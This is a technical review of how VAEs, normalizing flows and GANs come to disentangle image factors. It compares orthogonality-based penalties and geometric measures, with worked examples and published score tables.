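| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

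On the room pictures, the pattern ruined the scores of all four VAEs, while random noise did not lower them. Retuning the penalty strengths did not generally restore the scores. The results for the flat shapes are less clear, because noise alone also lowered some scores and lowered FactorVAE's more than the pattern did.

The factors were as independent in the altered pictures as in the originals, so independence can't explain the collapse. PCL's steady scores show that a method using independence together with information about time could still recover the factors. SlowVAE also uses information about time and has a proof of identifiability, but it evidently still relied on the local pattern of variation.

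The noise argument predicts this collapse, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that orthogonality will find the factors people care about. A defender of the geometric view could reply that the effects of the labelled factors had changed. A faint pattern can still vary quickly as a factor changes, so its derivatives may be large enough to change the angles between the Jacobian columns, and the labelled factors would then no longer have orthogonal effects. This reply is fair, but it implies that a barely visible change to the pictures can change which properties count as factors.

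*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) gives the data a still larger role. It argues that disentanglement occurs because the distances between images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, happen to correlate with the chosen factors, and that neither the regularisation term nor special algorithmic choices are responsible. The full-covariance experiment counts against the second claim, because the alignment disappeared even though the data and the reconstruction loss stayed the same. The two explanations are more compatible than the paper suggests, because the diagonal covariance aligns the axes with the local pattern of variation, and the data and the loss determine that pattern.

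### How orthogonal trained models are

If a VAE's training favours orthogonal effects, its Hadamard gap should be smaller than that of an ordinary flow. In 2026, Galperin and Köthe measured the gap in both kinds of model on 28×28-pixel celebrity portraits. They also compared these models with their own entropy-ordered flows, which use the gap as a penalty with weight λ.

These flows rank their latent variables by a quantity from the same researchers' earlier work. Galperin and Köthe, in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, introduced several information-based measures and used them to compare flow architectures and β-VAEs on handwritten characters. They found that architectures differ in how strongly they tend towards aligned, disentangled codes. The ranking uses the manifold entropy of a latent variable, which measures how much the images vary as that variable changes:

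Hᵢ = ½(1 + log 2π) + E[log |Jᵢ|]

for a standard normal prior. The entropy of all the generated images is then the sum of the Hᵢ minus the average Hadamard gap. When effects overlap, the sum counts some of the variation twice, and the gap is the amount of double counting. When the gap is small, each Hᵢ describes variation that belongs to one variable, much as variances do in PCA.

In the next table, a feature is stable if it reappears when the model is retrained from another random start. The attribute score measures how well the model disentangles labelled properties of the faces.

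| Model | Hadamard gap | Stable features | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.041 | 121 | 0.72 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 25 | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE | 0.38 | 16 | 0.72 |
| β-VAE | 0.50 | 10 | 0.46 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.55 | 10 | 0.44 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.77 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary flow | 1.6 | 0 | 0.00 |

The VAEs fall between the ordinary flow and the penalised ones, as expected from the noise argument, though the comparison is rough because the VAEs had 32 latent variables and the flows had 2,352. The VAEs are still far from orthogonal, so theorems that assume exact orthogonality describe them only loosely. An extra penalty on total correlation has no consistent effect on the gap, which is smaller for FactorVAE than for the β-VAE but slightly larger for the β-TCVAE.

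Models with smaller gaps generally have more stable features, but a small gap does not guarantee stability. A penalty of λ = 0.01 removed most of the ordinary flow's gap, yet only about four features reappeared from one run to the next. Many different codes can be nearly orthogonal, and training settled on the same one only with a stronger penalty.

The smallest gap also does not give the best match with labels. The flow with λ = 0.1 had a higher attribute score than the one with λ = 1, although its gap was four times as large. Its average MIG on the flat shapes was also higher (0.26 versus 0.14). On the room pictures, the two flows had similar MIG scores, but the flow with λ = 1 had higher DCI disentanglement (0.52 versus 0.41).

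Galperin and Köthe also checked whether the features came from the network's architecture. They shuffled the pixels of every portrait in the same way and trained a flow that had no information about which pixels were neighbours. After they reversed the shuffling, the features, including local ones such as gaze direction, matched those from ordinary portraits. The axes therefore seem to come from the data and the orthogonality penalty rather than from a built-in preference for local patterns.

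### What each view can claim

The geometric view best explains why an ordinary VAE has preferred axes. This supports the idea that orthogonality causes the axes to align with the factors, but not the idea that it defines the factors, because the preferred axes depend on the relative strengths of the factors' effects and on small details of the images.

Statistical independence can't explain why the axes of a plain VAE align with factors. It is a more plausible explanation when training gives extra weight to total correlation, or when a method such as PCL uses additional information, because independence can then distinguish codes that score equally under the basic VAE objective.

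On the subspace view, flexible posteriors may harm disentanglement less than the experiments' scores suggest, because MIG and DCI disentanglement penalise rotation. A VAE with a full-covariance or flow posterior might separate the factors just as well, but along directions other than the latent axes. Measuring IWO on these models would help settle this.

If these models lose only the rotation, a simple remedy under the after-training view is to train with a flexible posterior and look for the directions later. For a linear decoder, the VAE's preferred axes are the same ones SeFa would compute from the trained weights, so the VAE, like SeFa, has trouble separating two factors with equally strong effects.

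## Whether orthogonal effects match the factors people name

Training an ordinary VAE favours latent variables with orthogonal effects on the image. This helps users only if the factors they care about, such as position, size and shape, also change the image in orthogonal ways. One can check this by hand for simple shapes. Ordinary GAN training doesn't favour orthogonal effects, so researchers have added penalties for this and checked whether the factors then separate.

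### Discs, bars and squares

The following examples are calculations from first principles, not published results. When a white shape with a narrow soft edge moves slightly on a black background, only the pixels along its edge change, brightening where the edge advances and darkening where it retreats. The inner product of two effects is therefore a sum along the edge, whose terms are positive where both changes move the edge the same way and negative where they move it in opposite ways.

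Moving a disc right and moving it up have orthogonal effects on the image's pixels. Both moves brighten the upper right of the disc's edge and darken the lower left. On the other two quarters of the edge, one move brightens the pixels that the other darkens, so the contributions to the dot product cancel. Moves along the two diagonals, or along any other pair of perpendicular directions, also have orthogonal effects. Horizontal and vertical position are therefore only one of many pairs of factors that satisfy orthogonality.

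Now take a bar three times as long as it is wide, tilted by 45 degrees so that it rises to the right. Both moves meet every side at 45 degrees, so equal lengths of edge contribute equal amounts. At the two short ends, both moves push the edge the same way. Along the two long sides, they push it in opposite ways. The cosine between the effects is

(1 − 3)/(1 + 3) = −0.5

so the effects are 120 degrees apart. A bar that leans the other way gives +0.5. Over all tilts, the cosine averages zero, but its average size is 1/3. A test that averages the inner products over many pictures would therefore find horizontal and vertical position perfectly orthogonal, although the effects are at right angles only when the bar is upright or flat. The Hadamard gap can't cancel like this because it is never negative. It is 0.14 at 45 degrees and averages 0.07 over all tilts.

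The only perpendicular moves with orthogonal effects are along the bar and across it. If the tilt varies too, no set of latent variables can follow those directions everywhere, because sliding the bar along its length and then turning it leaves it in a different place from turning it first and then sliding it.

For other pairs of factors, whether the effects are orthogonal depends on details that the factors' names leave open. When a square grows about its centre, all four sides move outwards, and this change is orthogonal to moving the square up. If the square grows from a fixed base, as an object standing on a floor would, its top edge rises as it does when the square moves up, so the two changes are not orthogonal.

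| Shape and changes | Cosine between effects | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Disc: move right, move up | 0 | 90° |
| Bar tilted 45°: move right, move up | −0.5 | 120° |
| Square: move up, grow about the centre | 0 | 90° |
| Square: move up, grow from the base | 0.58 | 55° |
| Disc of radius 10 pixels: brighten, grow | 0.22 | 77° |

The last row assumes an edge one pixel wide. Brightening the disc and growing it overlap only in the edge pixels, so the angle is closer to 90 degrees for a larger disc or a sharper edge.

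### Hue and size

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, come close to measuring such angles for labelled factors. They generated pictures of a single object on a black background and varied its hue and size. Each picture is a mask m, which depends on size, multiplied by a colour ρ, which depends on hue. The inner product of the two effects is then

(m·m′)(ρ·ρ′)

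where the dashes stand for derivatives. The second bracket is zero if the colour vector keeps the same length as the hue changes. Hue and size then have orthogonal effects.

The standard hue scale does not keep that length constant. Between red, (1, 0, 0), and yellow, (1, 1, 0), the colour is (1, τ, 0), and its length rises from 1 to 1.41. The colour's contribution to the cosine is τ/√(1 + τ²), which reaches 0.71 at yellow. For the disc in the table, the full cosine would be at most 0.16, so the angle would be at least about 81 degrees. Past yellow, the inner product becomes negative as the red fades, so it averages to zero around the colour circle, as it does over the tilts of the bar.

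Gupta and colleagues derived these angles but measured only the lengths of the effects. The length of the hue effect grew roughly in proportion to the object's size, and the length of the size effect grew as the object's size to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted power of 0.5. Because these lengths vary, hue and size can be independent and have orthogonal effects but still violate the stricter condition of local isometry.

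An angle also describes only a small step, so it can't show whether a factor forms a closed circle. In the same study, the β-VAE variable most closely related to hue covered only part of the colour circle, and the part it covered depended on the starting picture. Its normalised mutual information with hue was 0.67, compared with 0.89 for Gupta and colleagues' own method, which is given a circular layout in advance.

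These results support orthogonality as an approximation for simple shapes, though exceptions are easy to construct. Measured angles for labelled factors in realistic photographs would be more informative, but published measurements are hard to find.

### The Hessian penalty

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, start from a different idea of separation, in which the change caused by one latent variable should not depend on the values of the others. For a single output of the generator, such as one pixel, let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the code. Its entry Hᵢⱼ records how the effect of zᵢ changes as zⱼ changes. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries:

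L_H = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼ²

For a whole image or layer, Peebles and colleagues take the largest value over all outputs.

Computing every Hessian during training would be slow, so they estimate the penalty with random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. With two latent variables,

vᵀHv = H₁₁ + H₂₂ ± 2H₁₂

The plus and minus signs are equally likely, so the variance of this number is 4H₁₂², twice the penalty. The same relationship holds for any number of variables. Three images give an approximate value of vᵀHv:

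[G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)]/ε²

Peebles and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and usually only two random vectors per step.

They tested the penalty on PGGAN with 12 latent variables, mostly by fine-tuning a trained generator. One dataset mixed 50,000 photographs of shoes with 50,000 outline drawings. After fine-tuning, a single variable switched between drawing and photograph, which no variable in the original model did cleanly. On pictures of one simple object that varied in four factors (colour, shape and two coordinates), about half of the 12 variables stopped having much effect.

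The harder dataset, CLEVR-Complex, has two objects with five factors each. As intended, the penalty raised the share of pixel Hessians whose largest entry lay on the diagonal, from 64% to 85%. But one latent variable still changed the colours of both objects, even though those colours are independent in the dataset. This result supports Peebles and colleagues' description of their penalty as a weak prior.

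The penalty also reduced image quality, which is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the features that a recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower values are better. On CLEVR-Complex, the FID was 5.5 for the plain GAN, 7.1 after fine-tuning with the penalty, and 21.1 when training used the penalty from the start.

### The orthogonal Jacobian penalty

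Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalise inner products between effects instead. Their method, OroJaR, adds up the squared off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ:

L_J = Σ_d Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (J_d,ᵢ · J_d,ⱼ)²

Here J_d,ᵢ is the effect of latent variable i on the output of layer d. The sum covers several layers of the generator, so OroJaR extends SeFa's idea beyond the first layer. It also applies the idea during training.

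The estimate uses the same random vectors, with JᵀJ in place of H. The quantity vᵀJᵀJv is the squared length of the combined change Jv, which two images are enough to approximate:

Jv ≈ [G(z + εv) − G(z)]/ε

If all the effects are orthogonal, then by Pythagoras' theorem this squared length is the same whatever the signs in v, so its variance is zero. In the earlier decoder with two latent variables and three pixels, the squared length is 45 for v = (1, 1) and 61 for v = (1, −1), so the variance is 64, twice the penalty of 32.

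The Hessian penalty squares the entries for each output separately and takes the largest result, so a positive value at one pixel can't offset a negative value at another. OroJaR instead adds up the products over a whole layer before squaring. Wei and colleagues argue that this suits factors such as shape, size and rotation, which change many of the same pixels in a coordinated way.

When the disc moves right, the change in a given edge pixel depends on the disc's vertical position, so the Hessian penalty is positive for the obvious code of horizontal and vertical position. An orthogonality penalty is zero for the same code, because the products of the two effects cancel when summed over the image. For the desk lamp and ceiling light, the Hessian penalty is zero and the orthogonality penalty is positive.

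| Code | Hessian penalty on pixels | Orthogonality penalty on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Disc: horizontal, vertical position | Positive | Zero |
| Desk lamp, ceiling light | Zero | Positive |
| Sum and difference of the lamps | Zero | Zero |
| Left brightness, right brightness | Zero | Zero |

Light from the lamps adds up, so every linear code for them has a Hessian of zero, and the Hessian penalty can't distinguish between the codes.

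The disc is also a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' claim that OroJaR indirectly makes the Hessian diagonal, because its effects are exactly orthogonal at every position but its mixed derivative is nonzero. They write the squared mixed derivative as four inner products between effects at neighbouring codes, and argue that all four become small if the effects vary smoothly. But the formula divides those inner products by the product of the two step sizes, so small inner products can still add up to a large mixed derivative. Allen also found a difference between the two properties in VAEs, where the Jacobian term became diagonal more clearly than the Hessian term.

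Halving every effect divides OroJaR's penalty by 16 without changing the angles between effects, a scaling problem that the Hadamard gap avoids. Peebles and colleagues met a similar problem when they penalised only early layers, because the generator could reduce the penalty without separating anything. They therefore placed their penalty after normalisation steps and at several depths.

### Scores on CLEVR

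Wei and colleagues compared the methods on PGGAN using a score called variation predictability, for which higher is better.

| Method | Shoes: score | Shoes: FID | One object: score | One object: FID | CLEVR-Complex: score | CLEVR-Complex: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 15.5 | 10.8 | 27.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| InfoGAN | 15.6 | 10.4 | 28.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 4.2 |
| SeFa | 24.1 | 10.8 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
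| Hessian penalty | 28.6 | 17.3 | 71.3 | 6.1 | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| OroJaR | 32.3 | 16.1 | 76.9 | 4.9 | 48.8 | 10.7 |

OroJaR has the highest score on all three datasets, but on CLEVR-Complex its FID is nearly double the plain GAN's (10.7 versus 5.5). SeFa has the same FID as the plain GAN because it changes only the directions, not the generator. Choosing new directions accounts for more than half of OroJaR's gain over the plain GAN in pictures with one object, but less than a quarter in pictures with two, so training with the penalty seems to matter more in complicated scenes.

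In the traversals that Wei and colleagues show, OroJaR's variable changes only the left object's colour, while the Hessian penalty's variable changes both objects' colours. This is encouraging, but orthogonality doesn't guarantee that each object's colour gets its own variable. If the two objects' colour effects are equally strong and change separate pixels, two variables can each change both colours and still have orthogonal effects, provided one changes them in the same direction and the other in opposite directions.

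A penalty on the absolute size of the Jacobian's entries can break that tie. When two equally strong effects act on separate pixels, the sum of absolute changes is 41% higher for the mixed pair than for the separate pair. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (2021) applied such a penalty to a VAE trained on pictures of three moving dots. Its latent variables lined up with the motions of individual dots more closely than a β-VAE's did.

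### What variation predictability measures

The score comes from Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, who wanted a measure for GANs that needs neither an encoder nor labelled factors. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of codes. The two codes in a pair differ in one randomly chosen latent variable.
2. Generate both images and subtract one from the other.
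3. Train a network to tell from the difference image which variable changed. It sees only a small share of the pairs, 1% or 10% depending on the dataset.
4. Test it on the remaining pairs. The score is its accuracy in per cent, averaged over three repeats.

The training set is deliberately small because a variable that always has the same recognisable effect takes few examples to learn, while one whose effect varies from picture to picture takes many.

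Zhu and colleagues compared the variation predictability score with the FactorVAE score, an older measure that uses the true factors. Across many VAEs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.82 on the room pictures but only 0.56 on the flat shapes. The worst disagreements came from models with a high β whose codes left out shape and rotation. These models still had high variation predictability because they separated position and size well.

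Wei and colleagues' own results show that a code can score highly without having one variable per factor. In one test, they gave the GAN only three latent variables for the pictures with four factors, so at least one factor could not have its own variable. OroJaR's third variable changed both shape and colour, yet its score of 90.7 was the highest in the study. Scores are not comparable between codes of different sizes, because a random guess is right a third of the time with three variables but only a twelfth of the time with 12.

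Unused variables cause another problem. On the pictures with one object, only five of OroJaR's 12 variables had a noticeable effect. If the other seven had changed nothing, the network could only have guessed among them, and the score could not have exceeded 50. It was 76.9, so either the network detected faint changes from some of the unused variables, or Wei and colleagues left those variables out of the test.

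Variation predictability measures how recognisable each variable's effect is, not whether it matches a factor that people would name. For Voynov and Babenko's anime faces, random directions were recognisable but not interpretable. The score may also be biased towards OroJaR, because making effects point in different directions should make them easier to tell apart. The table gives one number per method with no spread over random starts, so the lead of 48.8 over 42.9 may be partly due to chance.

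Both penalties can also be used to search for directions in a pretrained generator. In BigGAN, the two methods found almost the same directions. The cosine between them was 0.99 for turning a dog's head and for squashing its nose. Wei and colleagues prefer OroJaR's direction for zooming, but suggest that the fixed generator limits what either penalty can find.

The 2026 theorem by Simon and colleagues does not strictly apply to methods such as OroJaR, although they say it explains why those methods succeed. The theorem assumes exactly orthogonal effects on the output, while OroJaR only reduces inner products inside the network. Simon and colleagues also regard enforcing orthogonality in large generators as an open problem. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, says that identifiability from orthogonal Jacobians is not fully understood.

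### Orthogonal and uncorrelated

Wei and colleagues justify their penalty in two steps, neither of which holds in general. They write that the "orthogonality of two vectors indicates that they are uncorrelated", and that this encourages the changes to be independent.

Orthogonal effects can still be correlated across the pixels of an image. Their inner product is a sum over those pixels, but computing a covariance also requires subtracting each effect's average first. Suppose one variable brightens the left half of a picture and another brightens the right half. With one number for each half, the effects are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their inner product is zero. Subtracting each effect's average gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a correlation of −1.

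The two properties coincide when at least one effect averages to zero and both vary across the image. For example, moving a disc within the frame leaves the total brightness unchanged, so its effect averages to zero.

Independence of factors concerns how often their values occur together across many pictures, which a correlation across pixels does not measure. If every picture in a dataset shows the disc somewhere on the same diagonal line, its horizontal and vertical positions are perfectly correlated, but moving the disc right and moving it up still have orthogonal effects.

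### Orthogonal weights and orthogonal codes

Some methods that promise disentanglement through orthogonality impose it elsewhere. *Disentangling GAN with One-Hot Sampling and Orthogonal Regularization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces OOGAN, which builds on InfoGAN, where a network Q recovers the code from the generated image. OOGAN alternates between codes whose entries are all random numbers between 0 and 1 and codes in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. For the second kind, Q has to identify which entry is 1. This trains the generator to show one feature at a time and trains Q to encode that feature in a single entry.

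OOGAN applies orthogonality to Q's weights. A penalty reduces the cosine similarity between Q's convolution kernels, the small filters that scan an image, so that different parts of Q respond to different patterns. Liu and colleagues hope this gives each entry its own feature. But orthogonal kernels can still respond to the same factor, and the penalty does not directly constrain the angles between the generator's effects.

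*Orthogonality and graph divergence losses promote disentanglement in generative models* (2024) splits an autoencoder's code into equal parts, one for each expected attribute, and pushes the parts of each picture's code towards right angles with each other. The paper describes this as a proxy for statistical independence, but it is a weak one. The inner product multiplies numbers in matching positions in two parts, and these numbers have no natural connection. Rotating one part changes the inner product but not the information in either part. The experiments are also a narrow test because they used a reduced version of the room pictures.

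### Pixels, layers and perceptual features

All the angles so far depend on how one measures a change in an image. For example, raising a pixel's red value and raising its green value are orthogonal changes if one compares the three colour values separately, but if one compares only brightness, both changes increase it and the cosine between them is 1.

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, give a general formula. Suppose φ turns an image into a list of features, and the distance between two images is the distance between their features. If F is the Jacobian of φ, the inner product of two effects becomes

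(FJa)·(FJb) = aᵀJᵀ(FᵀF)Jb

If the features are pixels, F is the identity matrix and the formula becomes the ordinary inner product. Wang and Ponce mainly used LPIPS, a distance that approximates how similar two pictures look to people by comparing their activations in an image-recognition network.

To see how much the choice of image measure matters, they computed the whole matrix with each of LPIPS, squared pixel differences and SSIM (structural similarity), at 100 codes in each of three GANs. The table shows the average correlation between each matrix's entries and those of the LPIPS matrix.

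| Generator | Squared pixel difference | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| PGGAN | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The close agreement supports measuring effects in pixels, but it doesn't extend to every kind of data. For a GAN that generates piano music, the correlation was only 0.53 between a matrix based on the raw sound wave and one based on its spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time.

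Even for images, the matrices can be highly correlated and still disagree about some angles. In all these GANs, a few directions change the picture far more than the rest, and their large entries dominate the correlation. Suppose three orthogonal effects have squared lengths of 100, 1 and 1. If another measure differs only in putting the two weak effects 60 degrees apart, the correlation between the two matrices is still above 0.999. A subtle factor such as eyeglasses could therefore be orthogonal to another factor under one measure but not the other.

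OroJaR's results also depend on where in the network the penalty is applied. In their main tests, Wei and colleagues did not apply it to the pixels. They trained a six-layer GAN on the flat shapes with the penalty at different layers.

| Layers with the penalty | Variation predictability |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9 |
| First only | 47.6 |
| Second only | 48.1 |
| Third only | 50.2 |
| Fourth only | 36.4 |
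| Fifth only | 35.0 |
| First to fourth | 54.7 |
| First to fifth | 52.3 |

The penalty helped most in the first three layers and did little in the fifth, the closest to the image. One would expect the opposite if orthogonal changes in pixels separated the factors. Early layers hold a coarser description of the picture, in which position and shape may be easier to tell apart than in the edges of the final image. The score has the weaknesses described above, but they apply to every row of the table.

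StyleGAN2's path-length penalty, intended to improve image quality, also mildly encourages orthogonal effects. It encourages every latent direction to change the image by the same amount, and if they all did, perpendicular directions would have orthogonal effects. In practice, the amounts remain very unequal, which Wang and Ponce attribute to averaging along random directions. With n latent variables, the variance of the stretch along random directions is only 2/(n + 2) times the variance along the eigenvectors of the matrix. For 512 variables that is 0.4%, so the inequality barely affects a penalty that samples random directions.

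Wang and Ponce also asked people about directions with orthogonal effects. By construction, the matrix's eigenvectors have orthogonal effects in LPIPS features, either at one code or on average, depending on which the matrix describes. In tests with four GANs, 185 participants saw pictures changed along the ten strongest eigenvectors, the ten weakest, or random directions orthogonal to the 15 strongest. They rated from 1 to 9 how consistent the change was across five pictures and how hard it was to describe.

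| Directions | Participants who saw a change | Consistency | Difficulty of describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest eigenvectors | 93.5% | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random directions | 89.8% | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Weakest eigenvectors | 48.5% | 6.12 | 5.69 |

Participants found changes along the strongest eigenvectors slightly more consistent than changes along random directions, but no easier to describe. The weakest eigenvectors also have orthogonal effects, but about half of the participants saw no change along them, and those who did found it the hardest to describe.

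## What a test of near-orthogonality shows about an image generator

A report that a generator's directions are nearly orthogonal needs a comparison with random directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional latent space are nearly orthogonal too. In Wang and Ponce's study, the ratings of the strongest eigenvectors might have looked like a success without the same kind of comparison.

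### How orthogonal random directions are

The cosine between two random directions of length one in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until the first direction is (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine is then the first entry of the second direction, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and so averages zero. The squares of that direction's n entries sum to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/n, which makes the standard deviation 1/√n.

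| Latent variables | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of 95% of the angles |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 | 56° to 124° |
| 512 | 0.044 | 85° to 95° |

In a GAN with 512 latent variables, two random directions could easily be 87 degrees apart. In a GAN with 12, only about one random pair in seven would be that close to a right angle. The largest cosine also depends on the number of pairs. Ten random directions with 512 entries each form 45 pairs, and the largest of the 45 cosines is typically about 0.11.

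Large cosines are more informative than small ones. The age and gender normals that Shen and colleagues found in PGGAN have a cosine of 0.49, which is 11 standard deviations from zero, so chance can't explain it. The cosines between pose or smile and the other attributes are at most 0.10, which is about what unrelated directions would give.

Effects on the image have a different baseline. One might expect the effects of random latent directions to be almost exactly orthogonal, since a picture has hundreds of thousands of values. But a generator usually stretches a few latent directions far more than the rest, so the effects of random directions share those few strong components. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, the standard deviation of the cosine between two such effects is roughly

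√(λ₁² + … + λₙ²) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

With equal eigenvalues, this is 1/√n again. If 10 of 512 eigenvalues are 100 and the rest are 1, it is about 0.2, almost five times 1/√512. Two effects 80 degrees apart would then be unremarkable, but a set of effects whose pairwise angles are all within a degree or two of 90 would be unlikely by chance. Measured effects should therefore be compared with those of random latent directions in the same generator.

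### Orthogonality that the method imposes

If a method forces its directions to be orthogonal, their orthogonality isn't evidence about the generator. PCA and SeFa impose this constraint automatically, and Khrulkov and colleagues describe two ways to add it to other methods. One is a QR decomposition, which keeps the first direction and removes from each later direction its components along the earlier ones. Afterwards the cosine between any two directions is zero up to rounding error, however entangled the original directions were. The size of the correction can still show how much the original directions overlapped. If the decomposition turns a direction by 30 degrees in a 512-dimensional space, they overlapped far more than random directions would.

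Most methods impose orthogonality in only one place, so one can test whether it holds elsewhere. SeFa's directions have orthogonal effects on the first layer, but their effects on the pixels could be at any angle to each other. The singular vectors of a Jacobian have orthogonal effects at the latent code used to compute them, but not necessarily at other codes.

### Changes that leave a measure unmoved

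We can also learn what a measure shows by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the measure changes. For example, we can rotate a code or double the scale of one latent variable, which loses no information, or keep the code the same and compare images by different features. The table follows from the definitions. "Can change" allows for exceptions, such as rotating a standard normal distribution, which leaves total correlation at zero.

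| Measure | Rotate the code | Rescale one latent variable | Change the image metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two given latent directions | Same | Can change | Same |
| Hadamard gap | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Total correlation | Can change | Same | Same |
| MIG | Can change | Same | Same |
| DCI disentanglement | Can change | Same, if importances ignore scale | Same |
| IWO | Same | Can change | Same |

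In the rotated code for the ball, position is a multiple of c₁ + c₂ and size is a multiple of c₁ − c₂, so the two factors have orthogonal directions and IWO is 1. Doubling the scale of c₁ changes these directions. In terms of the rescaled c₁, position is a multiple of ½c₁ + c₂ and size is a multiple of ½c₁ − c₂. The new directions, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), have a cosine of −0.6, and IWO falls to 0.64, although each picture still has its own code and a linear model can still recover both factors exactly.

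Doubling the scale of a latent variable doesn't change MIG, because mutual information depends on which values occur together, not on their size. It doesn't change DCI with random forests either, because the trees' thresholds scale with the variable. With linear regression, the variable's weights halve, so DCI can change unless one standardises the variables first. The Hadamard gap also doesn't depend on a latent variable's scale, but it is the only one of the six that depends on how one measures a change in the picture.

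The first column matters most for claims about GAN directions. Rotating a set of orthogonal directions within the subspace they span keeps every latent cosine at exactly zero but can move MIG and DCI from one end of their range to the other. In *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) applied such rotations to a StyleGAN2 trained on faces. They took the subspaces that GANSpace and SeFa had found in W and chose new orthonormal axes inside each. They computed the best directions near each of many latent codes, expressed each set as a rotation within the subspace, and chose the rotation with the smallest total squared distance to these rotations. They scored the results with DCI, using 40 attribute classifiers to label 10,000 generated images.

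| Directions | DCI, original axes | DCI, new axes | FID after editing, original axes | FID after editing, new axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.312 | 0.336 | 8.90 | 8.63 |
| SeFa | 0.307 | 0.337 | 11.79 | 7.89 |

The gains in DCI are small, and the table doesn't show how much the scores vary across repeated runs. Still, the directions were perfectly orthogonal before and after, so a test of latent cosines would not have distinguished the two sets.

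### Directions that turn from one code to the next

A set of directions can be orthogonal at every code and still change from one code to another, just as the directions along and across a bar stay perpendicular but turn as the bar tilts. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, studied how much the directions change in StyleGAN2. They used the Jacobian of the mapping network, which turns the random code z into w. At a given z, the Jacobian's singular value decomposition gives orthogonal directions in W, ordered by how far w moves along each when z changes slightly. They call these directions the Local Basis and prove that it matches a PCA of the codes in a small neighbourhood, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to codes from the whole space. Computing the Local Basis takes about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

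This Jacobian covers only the mapping to w, not the generation of the image from w. The construction of the Local Basis makes its directions orthogonal in latent space, but does not ensure that their effects on the image are orthogonal.

To compare the directions at two codes, Choi and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the first k directions at each code and computed the principal angles between the two subspaces. If the columns of M and M′ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, the singular values of MᵀM′ are the cosines of these angles. These cosines also need to be compared with the values expected by chance. For random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space, the squared cosines average 50/512, so a typical cosine is about 0.31, seven times the typical value for two random single directions.

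They made five comparisons, with 1,000 samples for each except the random bases, which had 100. On the measure that combines all the principal angles, the distances from smallest to largest were between:

1. the Local Bases at two neighbouring codes
2. a Local Basis and GANSpace's directions
3. a Local Basis and SeFa's directions
4. the Local Bases at two random codes
5. two random orthogonal bases

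The directions at distant codes thus have more in common than expected by chance, but much less than the directions at neighbouring codes. Choi and colleagues conclude that W is warped, so any fixed set of directions can only partly fit it. The warping was visible when they moved codes 12 units along the leading GANSpace or SeFa directions, which badly distorted the faces and sharply raised the FID of 10,000 edited images. Moving along the Local Basis did much less damage, especially when they recomputed the directions along the way so that the path curved.

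Some of the same researchers later turned this into a score for a whole latent space. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, call it distortion and compute it as follows:

1. **Estimate the local dimension.** At each code, discard the tiny singular values of the Jacobian, then use a statistical test to decide how many of the rest are too large to be noise. At one code in W, 44 of 512 directions remained.
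2. **Compare distant codes.** Draw two random codes, take the subspaces that the remaining directions span, and compute the root mean square of the principal angles between them. Average over many pairs.
3. **Compare neighbouring codes.** Do the same for pairs whose random inputs z are only 0.1 apart.
4. **Divide** the first average by the second. A low ratio means that directions change little across the space.

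Calculating the distortion requires no labels or images. To check the distortion measure, Choi and colleagues computed it for the intermediate layers of the mapping network and compared it with how much more image quality, measured by FID, suffered when they edited along GANSpace's first direction instead of the Local Basis's. The correlations were 0.98 for a generator of cats and 0.81 and 0.70 for two generators of faces. Each correlation rests on few points because the mapping network has only eight layers. Even with eight points, a correlation has to reach 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

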